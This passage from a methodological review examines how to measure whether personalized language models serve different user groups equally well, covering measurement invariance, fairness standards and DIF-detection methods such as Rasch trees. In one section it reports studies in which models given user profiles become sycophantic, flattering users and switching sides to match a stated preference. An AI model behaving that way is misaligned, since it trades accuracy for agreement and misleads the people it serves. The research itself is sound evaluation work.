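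This describes the result well but may be too harsh on the models. If a model is given only someone's demographics, its best guess is close to the middle of the group, so even the best possible guesses would score near 100% on this measure. The problem is mostly that the profile contains so little. A guess that is better on average for Marta's demographic group could still give her a worse answer, and a developer who checked only the average would see an improvement.

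When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a conversation, the figure for the same five models fell to between 32 and 72%. They interpret this as less stereotyping. But another model had written the conversations from the same demographic profiles, and the correlation with people's real answers fell slightly for most models. The answers may instead have become noisier, which would also move them away from the middle of the group.

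How much a model knows about a group also matters. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predict how a group's answers divide between the options. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction is no better than assuming an even split. If 80% of a group says yes and the model predicts 65%, the prediction is halfway between an even split and the truth, so it scores about 50. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall, though newer models may do better.

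Scores generally fell when the models had to predict the answers of a specific group rather than the whole population. The drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious people are, 5.0 for political groups and 1.2 for gender. The researchers selected questions on which groups differ strongly, so the drop would probably be smaller on typical questions. They also defined each group by a single characteristic, so the results don't show how well models can represent secular people in a religious country. A developer who has a model play Marta would therefore be relying on untested knowledge about the kind of group for which scores fell most.

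### One identity, several cues

The result also depends on how the model learns about the user. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of signalling a user's age, gender or race to seven models. The eight tasks included medical questions, salary advice and judgments about who was at fault in a personal dispute. The paper made 24 comparisons for each type of cue, one for each combination of task and characteristic.

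| How the model learned about the user | Comparisons with significant differences between groups |
|---|---|
| Name in the developer's instructions | 1 of 24 |
| Earlier conversation with a real person | 9 of 24 |
| Explicit statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

The models appeared to treat these groups almost equally when only names indicated the user's group, but explicit statements revealed differences nearly everywhere. Earlier conversations often led to lower scores for white users and higher scores for Black users, but explicit statements reversed this on two tasks. The models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the prompt stated their age.

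Weeber and colleagues consider earlier conversations the most realistic cue, since a model sees one whenever a user sends a second message. This seems right, but their results for that cue are the hardest to interpret. They used only five conversations per group and didn't control the topics, so a difference between groups could come from what those few people discussed. An explicit statement isolates the characteristic but is less realistic, because people rarely mention their race when asking about a headache. A model may also reasonably treat the statement as a request to use that information.

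A developer could send Marta's request with no information about her, then with her name and location, and finally with the sentence "I'm not religious" added. If the model suggests a baptism in the second case but not in the third, it is guessing from her name and location, but the guess can be corrected. If it still suggests a baptism in the third, it gives her name and location more weight than what she says about herself, which is a clear failure of personalized alignment.

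### Value profiles that may not be comparable

Grouping people by values requires a questionnaire, and questionnaires, like adherence scores, can lack measurement invariance. If the questions work differently in two countries, users labeled "traditional" in one may have little in common with those given the same label in the other.

The evidence that the main value surveys are comparable across countries is mixed. Wightman and colleagues cite research in which value scores from the World Values Survey failed even the configural and metric tests outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Other studies they cite support metric invariance for the shorter value questionnaire in the European Social Survey. *GYROval* cites an analysis of a widely used index of emancipative values, which include autonomy, equality and having a say. The analysis found that only the part about free choice was comparable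 between countries. In the wider dispute described earlier, Welzel, who created the index, rejects strict invariance as a requirement.

Metric invariance isn't enough for comparing averages. Wightman and colleagues consider the questions stable enough for their comparison, but their agreement score uses people's raw answers, so it could show a gap for a country whose residents merely use the scale differently. However, they found that a tendency to choose extreme answers didn't explain their main findings.

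For most of the models, country explained much less of the variation on the 21 questions from the value questionnaire than on the full set. These questions may be more comparable between countries, or countries may really differ less on basic values than on the political opinions that the full set also covers. The agreement scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Errors in a value profile are especially hard to detect when the same profile is used to define the group, guide the model and score its responses. Suppose a questionnaire describes someone who follows the customs of their religion or family. Marta says this person is very like her, because she loves her family's holiday meals. The system records that she values tradition and suggests a baptism. The judge scores the suggestion highly because it matches her profile, and the analyst counts Marta as a traditional user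 whom the system served well.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh deliberately define alignment as consistency with the profile rather than the user's own opinion of the response, so their scores couldn't reveal an error like this. Avoiding this circularity requires evidence that doesn't come from the profile. Marta could choose between a response written for her profile and one written for a different profile, and researchers could test the value questions for differential item functioning (DIF) between countries before using them to form groups.

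Assigning people to the wrong groups can also hide a gap. Suppose a model's adherence score is 10 points lower for secular users than for religious ones, the groups are the same size, and the questionnaire puts 20% of each in the wrong group. The measured gap would be only 6 points, because each assigned group includes members of the other.

### Models that answer value questionnaires

Many studies give questionnaires to models and check which group of people the models answer most like. This adds another measurement problem, because a model's answers may have little to do with the content of the questions.

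*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a personality questionnaire. The questionnaire pairs statements such as "I worry about things" with opposites such as "I keep my cool". Like the reversed questions described earlier, these pairs separate a trait from a habit of giving high or low ratings regardless of content.

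Such response bias accounted for 9 to 16% of the variation between people and 81 to 90% of the variation between models. *GYROval* quotes these figures, but they come from Meyer and colleagues' personality data, so the shares could differ for value questionnaires. The bias was smaller in commercial models than in open ones, but it didn't disappear.

*GYROval* has a similar weakness. It measures models' values with 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable options, and reports how often a model chooses the option that counts towards a given value. That option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it, and the order was the same in every run of the main evaluation. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore appear to hold those values. Such a habit could be as stable as the reported rankings, which changed little across topics and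 roles for all 20 models, and stayed fairly stable for the 11 models also tested in Russian and at a second sampling temperature. The researchers report that a pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but they no longer have the details needed to judge how sensitive it was. They plan to repeat the test with the options reversed.

Small changes in how a model is surveyed can matter more than differences between cultures. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models survey questions with the answer options in ascending or descending order, and asked for either a number or the full text of the answer. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model could therefore seem closest to one country in one format and to a different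 country in another.

In another experiment, GPT-4o compared the value of lives in different countries. It seemed to favour some countries when it had to choose, but always picked "no preference" when that was an option. This shows that a ranking from forced choices is weak evidence of a stable preference. It doesn't prove that the model values all lives equally, since a neutral option is also an easy way to avoid the question.

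These results are also a reason for caution about Wightman and colleagues' findings. They asked each question 20 times, but always with the same wording and order of options, so the repetitions don't show how much the agreement scores depend on the format. Tests of adherence avoid part of this problem because they score the advice a model gives rather than the values it reports. The adherence scores can still depend on the wording of the request and the judge's prompt.

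### Choosing a grouping and disclosing it

The right grouping depends on what the developer wants to know.

| Question | Grouping | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model serve people in some places or demographic categories worse? | Country or demographic category | How much scores vary within each group |
| Does the model follow some priorities less readily than others? | Measured values | The questionnaire, and evidence that it works the same way in the countries compared |
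| Does the model treat people differently because of who they seem to be? | Information given to the model | The exact wording of each cue and its place in the prompt |

Some failures appear only when an analyst combines groupings, for example by looking at secular users in religious countries. But combining 30 countries with 19 leading values makes 570 groups, and recruiting 50 users for each would take 28,500 people. It is more realistic to test a few combinations, chosen in advance because there is a specific reason to expect failures in them.

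Choosing the groups in advance also guards against false findings. If an analyst tries 20 independent groupings and none has a real gap, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant gap at the 5% level. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods before testing cultural alignment, and the same practice would suit comparisons of adherence. A published comparison should say when the researchers chose the groups, how they assigned people to them and what results they got for any other groupings they tried. It should also say whether the model received the information used to form the groups, because a lower score with secular users means something very different if the model was never told they were secular.

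## Equal adherence and equal benefit from personalization

After choosing the groups, a developer has to decide what serving them equally well means. There are at least four possible standards, and they can conflict. Let A be a group's average score with a personalized model, B its score with the same model before personalization, and C the best score any model could reach with that group.

Suppose the score is how often a model correctly predicts which of two replies a user will choose. Consistent users make their usual choice 90% of the time, and changeable users make theirs 70% of the time. A model does best by always predicting the usual choice, so its accuracy can't exceed 90% with consistent users or 70% with changeable ones. In this example, personalization raises accuracy from 75% to 81% with consistent users and from 60% to 63% with changeable ones.

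| Standard | Requirement | Consistent users | Changeable users | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | A is the same | 81% | 63% | No |
| Equal gain | A − B is the same | 6 points | 3 points | No |
| Equal closeness to the best achievable | A / C is the same | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| No group made worse off | A is never below B | 81%, up from 75% | 63%, up from 60% | Yes |

A better model wouldn't resolve the conflict. Even a perfect model would score 90% for consistent users and 70% for the others, with gains of 15 and 10 points. The developer could equalize the scores only at 70% or below, which would leave consistent users with a lower score than they had before personalization.

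Requiring equal scores makes sense when the best achievable score is the same for everyone, as with questions that have a correct answer. Requiring that no group be worse off is better seen as a minimum, because a model that gains 20 points with one group and nothing with another would meet it. A developer who publishes A, B and an estimate of C for each group lets readers apply whichever standard they prefer.

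### Estimating the best achievable score

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to define the "room for personalization" as the gap between the accuracy of an unpersonalized reward model and the consistency of the user's own choices. The paper suggests that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9, based on the values of Cronbach's alpha that researchers consider desirable for questionnaires. But alpha measures how strongly the answers to related questions vary together, so an alpha of 0.9 doesn't mean that a model could predict 90% of a person's choices.

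A more direct method is to ask users the same question twice. Someone who makes her usual choice with probability c gives the same answer both times with probability

r = c² + (1 − c)²

The repeat rate is 82% for consistent users and 58% for changeable ones, lower than the cap in both groups. A developer can convert the repeat rate r to the cap c with c = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2 if users are about equally consistent on every question.

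Dividing accuracy by the cap can also mislead, because random guessing already gives 50% accuracy in both groups. If the model correctly identifies a user's usual choice with probability q and the cap is c, its accuracy is qc + (1 − q)(1 − c). Accuracies of 81% and 63% are each nine tenths of their group's cap, but they imply that the model identifies the usual choice about 89% of the time for consistent users and 83% for changeable ones.

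A low cap may result from a flaw in the test. People who find a question confusing answer it less consistently, which lowers their cap and makes the model look closer to the best achievable score. If a poor translation caused the confusion, a developer who accepts the cap is excusing a low score that might not be justified with a clearer question.

### How much each standard depends on invariance

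Comparing scores directly requires scalar invariance. Comparing gains requires less, because a constant difference in severity affects A and B equally and cancels out when gains are measured in logits. The loadings must still be equal, and the judge must treat personalized and generic answers alike.

Checking whether a group is worse off is easier still, since it compares only answers given to the same group. A higher score has to mean a better answer for that group, but the groups don't have to share a scale. Checking how close each group gets to its best achievable score is the hardest, because it also requires a reliable estimate of that score for each group.

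None of the adherence results below includes a test of measurement invariance or differential item functioning (DIF) between the groups compared. How much this matters depends on which standard the result is meant to support.

### Users whose preferences are rare

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets. For each user, they calculated how often the majority's choice matched the user's own, which shows roughly what a model without personalization could achieve.

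| Dataset | Users | Match with the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated users with opposing tastes in expertise, detail and style | 51 to 59% |
| TL;DR | Five people who compared summaries of Reddit posts | 81 to 87% |
| Personal-LLM | Eight simulated users, each based on a different reward model | 33 to 93% |

When users disagreed strongly, the choice of method changed performance by up to 36%. On TL;DR, where they mostly agreed, nearly all the methods performed about equally, because there was little room for personalization.

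Choosing a method by its average accuracy can be wrong for some users, as the paper's results for individual users in Personal-LLM show. An ordinary reward model poorly predicted the preferences of the simulated user who matched the majority only 33% of the time. Training a separate model for each user preserved this user's preferences. The method with the best average accuracy, which learns from all users together, preserved them only partly.

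This is a single simulated user, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Simulated users in this dataset are perfectly consistent, so a low cap can't explain the poor predictions. The score is whether the reward model predicts the user's choice, so no judge is involved. An invariance test could still show whether choices between some pairs of responses are harder to predict for some users.

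In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied the problem with more users. They define minority-preference users by support rate, which measures how common a user's preferences are in the population. In a version of Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users with the lowest support rates. In a second dataset, DSP, each user has one of five preference types, and the three minority types each make up 5% of users.

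Pareto Fairness Optimization (PAFO) is designed to achieve a Pareto improvement, which makes at least one group better off and none worse off. It trains a reward model on data from all users, then trains a copy further on data from minority users. Finally, it trains a single model to reproduce the preferences that each reward model predicts for its own group. This final model does not require a user's group as input.

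| Reward model | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| GPO, a personalized method | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF, a personalized method | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| More weight on minority users | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Minority specialist | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
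| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Low minority scores are almost guaranteed without personalization, since a model that predicts common preferences will be wrong about people who don't share them. More worryingly, personalization can lower those scores further. On Personal-LLM, GPO slightly improved predictions for the majority but reduced minority accuracy from 56.7% to 34.0%, which is worse than guessing.

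PAFO raised accuracy for both groups on Personal-LLM. On DSP, it made no group worse off than P-RLHF, the method it builds on, but missed that standard by a trivial 0.04 points when compared with no personalization. Scores were still far from equal, with a 16-point gap between the groups on Personal-LLM. The gains were also unequal, but they favoured the minority, which gained 18 points while the majority gained three.

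The minority specialist's score is a rough estimate of the best achievable. Its 86.7% on Personal-LLM is close to what the majority gets, so minority preferences aren't much harder to predict in principle. PAFO closed 61% of the gap between no personalization and the specialist on Personal-LLM, and 84% on DSP. Zhao and colleagues reasonably say that PAFO isn't meant to match the specialist, which is much worse for the majority, but the remaining gap shows that a single model still serves minority users less well than it might.

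PAFO's advantage over simpler methods is less certain. The minority percentages on Personal-LLM are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests about 300 test choices. PAFO's lead over giving minority users more weight would then be five choices. The two minority averages could also hide users who became worse off, especially on DSP, where the average covers three different types of preference.

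### Equal averages across clusters

A developer can also compare accuracy across clusters of similar users. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model that first describes what a user seems to want and then scores responses against that description. The paper sorted these descriptions into 50 clusters and tested whether predictions were less accurate for small clusters on the PRISM data, which come from real people.

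Average accuracy was 65.32% when every test case counted equally and 65.21% when every cluster did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't favour majority users. The comparison supports this only in a narrow sense, because

average per case − average per cluster = Cov(cluster size, accuracy) / average cluster size

A difference near zero means that accuracy has little linear relationship with cluster size. Accuracy can still differ between clusters, and here it ranged from 58.1% to 75.1%.

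These differences may not be real either. The median cluster had 105 cases, so its accuracy has a standard error of almost five percentage points. The standard deviation between clusters was only four points, so chance alone could explain the whole spread. The smallest cluster had 18 cases, far too few to detect even a serious failure.

The clusters also depend on the model's descriptions of users. As with value profiles, people it describes inaccurately may be put in the wrong group, which would hide the failure. Detecting this requires a search for failing groups that doesn't rely on those descriptions. Without each cluster's accuracy before personalization or its cap, we can't tell whether the clusters benefited equally.

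### Who benefits from a profile

The most detailed study of unequal benefit is *UXBench Pro*, which compares answers written with and without a user's profile. Its 1,000 cases come from real conversations with a Chinese AI assistant. Each profile has seven attributes, including age, region, education and the price of the user's device. Another is the user's habit of giving feedback, which resembles a response style. Silent users almost never react to answers, and light responders react occasionally. Critical users react mostly negatively, lenient users mostly positively, and expressive users often react both ways.

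Seven assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered each case with and without the profile. A reward model then predicted which answer the user would prefer. It was trained on cases where users asked for a new answer, on the assumption that they liked the new one better.

| User's feedback habit | Profile-based answer preferred |
|---|---|
| Expressive | 62.8% |
| Critical | 61.3% |
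| Lenient | 43.9% |
| Silent | 39.5% |
| Light | 38.1% |

A figure below 50% means that personalization made the answers worse on average. Silent users and light responders make up 65.6% of the sample, so the pooled figure is 45.2%, and personalization seems harmful overall. The reported figure with each group weighted equally is 49.9%, which suggests no effect. (The plain average of the five rates is 49.1%, which suggests the same.) The pooled figure describes the average user in this sample and the weighted one describes the average group, but neither shows that two groups appear to benefit while three appear to lose.

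GPT-5.5 was the only assistant that made no feedback group worse off. The evaluator preferred GPT-5.5's profile-based answers in 57.1% of comparisons for light responders and 72.0% for critical users. But it ranked sixth of seven in overall quality, so a developer who chose an assistant on that basis would probably miss the one that used profiles best.

### The scrambled-profile control

The verdict also depends on whether the evaluator can see the profile. It preferred the profile-based answers in 37.5% of comparisons when it couldn't see the profile and in 45.2% when it could. The answers were the same in both cases, so the entire increase of 7.7 percentage points came from a change in the evaluator's judgments.

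The evaluator's judgements may have shifted because some answers suited the user, but any profile in its prompt might also have shifted them towards answers that sound personal. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the true profile with a scrambled one. If the mere presence of a profile caused the shift, a scrambled one should shift them just as much.

Scrambling the profiles removed 57% of the 7.7-point shift, so about 4.4 points depend on the profile matching the user. The other 3.3 would appear even with a wrong profile. Matching explained 66% of the effect for expressive users but only 34% for silent ones. Much of the apparent benefit for silent users therefore has little to do with who they are.

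This control shows that the evaluator uses the content of profiles, but an invariance test would also have to show that it uses that content equally well for every group.

### Assistants or evaluator?

Some of the differences in *UXBench Pro* clearly come from the assistants. All of them except GPT-5.5 systematically shortened their answers when they received a profile, and those that shortened more scored lower (a correlation of 0.96, though across only seven assistants). Lower scores don't necessarily mean that the shorter answers served users worse. Excessive length was one of the most common complaints in the original conversations, so the evaluator may favour long answers more than users do. Alternatively, the assistants may have cut useful content along with the padding.

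The evaluator is fairly accurate overall. On 800 pairs with known user choices, it picked the answer the user chose 76.9% of the time without the profile and 81.9% with it, close to the human average of 82.7%. The benchmark doesn't report these figures by feedback group, where they matter most. Silent users, by definition, rarely ask for a new answer, so they probably contributed few of the examples used to train the evaluator.

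Random errors by the evaluator would make the gaps look smaller than they are. If the evaluator were right 82% of the time in every group and its errors favoured neither answer, the observed rates of 62.8% and 38.1% would correspond to true rates of 70% and 31%. But an evaluator that systematically favours generic answers for some groups could create a gap where none exists.

The profile makes such a bias possible because it states the feedback habit in words. For example, one profile describes a user who "tends to be critical and dislike-prone when judging responses". The evaluator may have learned to associate this label with a preference for tailored answers. Changing only the label and keeping the two answers fixed would test this. The researchers ran similar tests on other attributes. Changing the user's expertise shifted accuracy on matters of style by 11 percentage points, while changing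 the region had essentially no effect. They don't report a similar test for feedback habits.

The best evidence would come from having silent and expressive users choose between the two answers themselves. The sample is also unusual because every case comes from a conversation that received negative feedback, so its silent users are people who rarely react but did this time. The contrast between GPT-5.5 and the other assistants probably reflects a real difference in behaviour, but it isn't yet clear that personalization fails silent users.

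### Unequal effects on accuracy

Personalization can also change aspects of an answer unrelated to the user's preferences. The correct answer to a maths problem is the same for everyone, so accuracy scores should be equal across user groups.

*TriAlign* (2026) compares accuracy across users of different genders and social classes on AIME25, a set of competition maths problems, and StereoSet, a test of stereotypes. The base model's accuracy differed substantially between groups. Training it jointly for accuracy, consistency across users and personalization made the results much more even. Removing the fairness term from the training objective lowered the worst results and widened the gaps again.

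The comparison uses raw accuracy with no invariance test. This matters less than usual for the maths problems, since the same answer key applies to every group. Chance is a bigger concern because AIME25 has only 30 problems. Each is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small gaps between groups could easily be noise unless the model attempted each problem many times.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3% on standard questions whose answers don't depend on the user. The paper doesn't break this loss down by group, so the result is not yet evidence that personalization harms some groups more than others.

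Their results on advice come closer to showing unequal treatment. For each simulated user, a language model marked which of the possible suggestions would be useful. Without a profile, 13 models mentioned 81.3% of the useful suggestions on average, compared with 43.5% with one. Human raters still found the two kinds of answers about equally useful (4.5 out of 5 with a profile and 4.6 without), but people can't easily notice that an answer leaves out a suggestion they never saw.

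When users asked about ways to earn extra income, the suggestions that models omitted varied with the user's demographics. Models steered young users towards online surveys and small digital tasks, and women towards selling crafts. Users in poor health were less likely to hear about consulting. This looks like stereotyping, but it comes from a single question with 42 possible suggestions, of which about two per attribute would show a significant difference by chance. The comparison also counted suggestions that wouldn't have been useful to the person. A test limited to useful suggestions, with an invariance check on the language model's judgments of usefulness across groups, would be more convincing.

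### Unequal effects on flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or balance. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and asked them again under 20 personalization conditions. At least three quarters of the profiles led to sycophancy for 57.8% of the questions, while a quarter or fewer did for only 5.5%. Sycophancy therefore seems to be mostly a reaction to having any profile.

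A general tendency can still affect users differently. When the researchers reversed the preference stated in the profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. Two users with opposing views could get equally sycophantic answers and end up further apart. The study has no invariance test. Human annotators agreed with 84.8% of the judge's sycophancy assessments they checked, but this figure doesn't show whether the judge is equally reliable for different kinds of users.

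Training a model on a group's opinions can change its behaviour even when the prompt contains nothing about the group. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four models to 13 American demographic groups using answers to opinion surveys. They used the same amount of training data for groups they compared with each other, such as Democrats and Republicans. They measured how often each model's preferred answer to a new question matched the group's most common answer.

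With the most effective training method, scores improved for every group, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened in every comparison. The increase was statistically clear for politics, gender and marital status. Models matched Democrats better from the start and improved more for them, so the political gap roughly doubled. Models initially matched women less well than men, but improved about three times as much for women and ended up matching them better. This result meets the standard of making no group worse off, but not the standards of equal scores or equal gains.

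Zhao and colleagues caution that unequal gain isn't necessarily unfair, because some groups may give less consistent answers or start further from the model's default. Inconsistency matters less here than in the example of changeable users, because the target is the group's most common answer, and a perfect model could score 100% with every group. But as few as 31 people may have determined that answer, and if two options were nearly tied, the target could be wrong. The study didn't test whether the groups understood the survey questions the same way.

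The side effects also differed between the groups. The researchers showed the adapted models Reddit posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, and a language model rated how strongly each reply affirmed the poster. Adapting to Democrats made replies more affirming in three of the four models, while adapting to Republicans made them less affirming in all four. The two shifts were similar in size. Models adapted to Democrats also abandoned fewer correct answers when a user challenged them.

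All models within a comparison answered the same posts, and the researchers measured each model's change from its own starting point, so the judge's overall severity can't explain the difference. They ran no invariance test to check whether the judge mistook political views for warmth. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a related problem: a model may side with a post's author because it has learned the group's views, on family obligations for example, rather than because of a tendency to please.

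Many models became more sycophantic on some of the seven measures and less on others, so averaging the measures would have hidden much of the change. Of the 52 models trained with the most effective method, nine had an average change close to zero even though at least one measure had shifted by more than a standard deviation.

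## Finding failures in groups that nobody listed

Averaging over users can hide a failure as easily as averaging over measures. Suppose a model's adherence score is 82% with 95% of users and 50% with the other 5%. The overall average is 0.95 × 82 + 0.05 × 50 = 80.4%, only 1.6 points lower than if the model scored 82% with everyone. A developer who compares groups chosen in advance will find the failure only if the 5% are one of those groups.

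Testing each attribute separately can miss a failure that depends on a combination of two, even when the list of attributes is complete. In this constructed example, a model tends to give younger users short answers and older users detailed ones, even when they ask for the opposite. The four groups, defined by age and requested answer length, are the same size.

| | Wants short answers | Wants detailed answers | Average |
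|---|---|---|---|
| Younger users | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Older users | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Average | 75% | 75% | 75% |

There is no gap between the age groups or between the two preferences, yet half the users get an adherence of only 60%.

Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of an average that hides how badly a model does for a minority of users. They trained language models to predict whether people in emotional support conversations would rate the support highly. On a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, one model scored 0.71 for all users together, but 0.84 for the majority and 0.28 for the minority. The minority consists of people who gave high ratings at most 60% of the time, so a model that nearly always predicts satisfaction will do badly with them.

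### Low adherence or an uneven test

Some methods search for users with low scores. Others search for users for whom certain criteria are unusually hard or easy compared with the rest, which amounts to testing for differential item functioning (DIF) without choosing the groups first.

If every criterion is one logit harder to pass for left-handed users, only a search for low scores would find the group, because DIF tests can't detect a shift shared by all criteria. If instead the bluntness criterion is one logit harder for them and the brevity criterion is one logit easier, their average score hardly changes, so only a search for DIF would find the group.

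| Method | What it looks for | What it needs | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch tree | Changes in the relative difficulty of criteria | Shared criteria and recorded user attributes | Misses a shift that affects all criteria equally |
| Rasch mixture model | The same | Shared criteria and many results per user | Finds classes that may be hard to interpret |
| Subgroup search | Low scores | Scores and features of users or prompts | Raises false alarms and accepts the judge's errors as real |

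The search result alone doesn't show whether the model has low adherence and needs improving, or the test is uneven and needs a better criterion or judge. To find out, someone still has to read the responses or compare the judge's scores with ratings from the users concerned.

### Rasch trees

A Rasch tree, which Strobl, Kopf and Zeileis (2010) introduced in *A New Method for Detecting Differential Item Functioning in the Rasch Model*, fits a Rasch model to the scores and splits users wherever the difficulties of the criteria change:

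1. Estimate one set of difficulties for all users.
2. Sort the users by each recorded attribute, such as age, and test whether their results drift away from the shared model.
3. If they do, split the users on the attribute with the strongest evidence of drift, at the value where two separate sets of difficulties fit best.
4. Repeat within each part until no test is significant or the parts are too small.

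For example, if a brevity criterion is too hard for users under 30, they will fail it more often than the shared model predicts. A running total of these deviations, taken from youngest to oldest, moves steadily away from zero until age 30 and then returns. Without DIF, the total only fluctuates randomly.

Strobl and colleagues illustrate the method with 200 simulated people and 20 questions. The tree first separated men from women, then split the men at age 34. Age had no significant effect in the whole sample (p = 0.11), so a test of age alone would have missed the difference between younger and older men. Splitting the men at the overall median age of 45 could also have hidden it, because men aged 35 to 45 would be in the younger group.

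But the tree tests only one attribute at a time. If the difficulties reversed between groups as the scores do in the table of younger and older users, neither attribute would show drift by itself, and the tree would never make its first split. Directly testing a few plausible combinations of attributes avoids this problem.

*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (Zeileis, 2024) applied the method to a maths exam that 729 students took in two sessions, with partly different questions on the same topics. The tree separated the two sessions, then split each into weaker and stronger students. One question was much harder in the second session, although the two versions posed very similar problems. The tree located this difference, but explaining it required knowledge of the course. The first session's version came from the previous semester's exam, which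 students had probably used for practice.

Among the weaker students, all the questions were about equally hard. Guessing could produce this pattern, so a split doesn't always mean that a question favours one group. The Rasch model also assumes that all criteria distinguish equally well between good and bad responses, so a tree may split when some distinguish better than others.

A tree's splits can also change from sample to sample. Strobl, Schneider and colleagues, in *Using the raschtree Function for Detecting Differential Item Functioning*, refitted a tree for a general knowledge quiz on 50 random subsets of its 1,075 participants. Every tree split on gender, but only 60% split on how often people visited the website of the magazine that ran the quiz. Each subset contained only 63% of the participants, which makes real differences harder to detect and explains some of this variation.

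An ordinary Rasch tree shows the difficulty of every item, here a criterion, in each group, but the analyst has to work out which difficulties changed. *Item focussed Trees for the Identification of Items in Differential Item Functioning* (Tutz and Berger, 2015) describes a method that grows a separate tree for each item, which identifies both the faulty criterion and the users it affects.

Similar trees exist for paired choices. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) uses them to find kinds of data on which recommendation algorithms rank differently. A developer could use them to find users who rank models differently. Such differences can be large. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that in votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), preferences reversed between groups 42 to 47% of the time for the five most disputed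 pairs of models, mostly between English and non-English prompts. A split like this shows that groups prefer different models. It isn't a fault in the test, and it doesn't prove that any one model serves a group badly.

### Mixture models

A Rasch mixture model needs no user attributes. It assumes that users belong to a few unknown classes, each with its own difficulties, and infers the classes from patterns of passes and fails. The algorithm starts with a rough guess at the classes, estimates the difficulties in each, recalculates how likely each user is to belong to each class, and repeats the last two steps until the results settle.

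Suppose 90% of users are in class 1 and 10% in class 2. At a given level of true adherence, a response passes the bluntness criterion 80% of the time in class 1 and 40% in class 2, and the brevity criterion 50% of the time in class 1 and 70% in class 2. A user's response fails on bluntness and passes on brevity. The chance of that pattern is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 in class 1 and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 in class 2. Taking the sizes of the classes into account, the probability that the user belongs to class 2 is

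(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9 × 0.10) = 32%

If three independent conversations all show this pattern, the probability rises to 89%. A mixture model therefore needs many results per user, which personalized benchmarks rarely have.

Zeileis tested whether a mixture model could find the weaker and stronger students in the first exam session without using their earlier test results. It found classes of 235 and 73 students with much the same patterns as in the tree, but the tree identified the groups better because it could use the earlier results. Zeileis had also set the number of classes to two in advance. In practice the analyst has to choose the number, and an extra class may only compensate for some other way the Rasch model fits badly.

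The classes also come without descriptions. Analysts usually compare the members' recorded attributes afterwards, which works only if someone recorded the attribute that matters.

Fu and colleagues used a related method to sort users by preference. They trained two models and repeatedly assigned each user to the one that better predicted the user's conversations. This raised the minority's score from 0.28 to 0.61 for the model described above. But they used the same validation data to choose the best of ten rounds and to report its score, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated. When they divided the users further, some subgroups had scores as low as 0 or as high as 1, but with only two to five members, these subgroups were too small for such scores to mean much.

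### Subgroup search

The most direct way to find badly served users is to search for low scores. SliceLine, a widely used program, lists combinations of features with high error rates. For adherence, the features could describe the user, the prompt or both, such as "mixes two languages" and "asks about health". *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a limited number of labelled examples to guide the search towards errors that belong together.

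*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts the test behind Rasch trees to find groups for which a model's errors differ. It distinguishes bias, such as an essay-scoring program consistently marking non-native speakers too low, from variance, such as the program grading some of them accurately and others arbitrarily. A developer could apply the same method to the difference between a judge's score and the user's own rating, to find groups for which the judge's scores are unreliable or consistently too high or too low.

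In Debelak's simulations, the more powerful version of FairTree examined 500 essays. When 50 of them came from a minority whose average error was 0.25 points larger than everyone else's, it detected a difference 32% of the time. With 100 minority essays, it did so 91% of the time. When gender and essay topic were correlated but only the topic affected the errors, FairTree always detected a problem but singled out the topic in only 66% of cases.

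SliceLine found nothing in these simulations at its default setting. At a more sensitive setting, it reported a group in 94% of the 100-essay samples that contained no real difference. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Debelak designed the simulations to evaluate FairTree, and SliceLine is a search tool rather than a significance test. But the result still shows that a list of high-error groups needs a separate check.

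Dividing a continuous attribute into ranges can obscure which users a failure affects. When Debelak added an error to a model's income predictions for everyone under 25 and then grouped ages by decade, FairTree put the boundary of the affected group at 35 instead of 25.

### Sample size and false alarms

To compare two groups with pass rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent cases required in each is about

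n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

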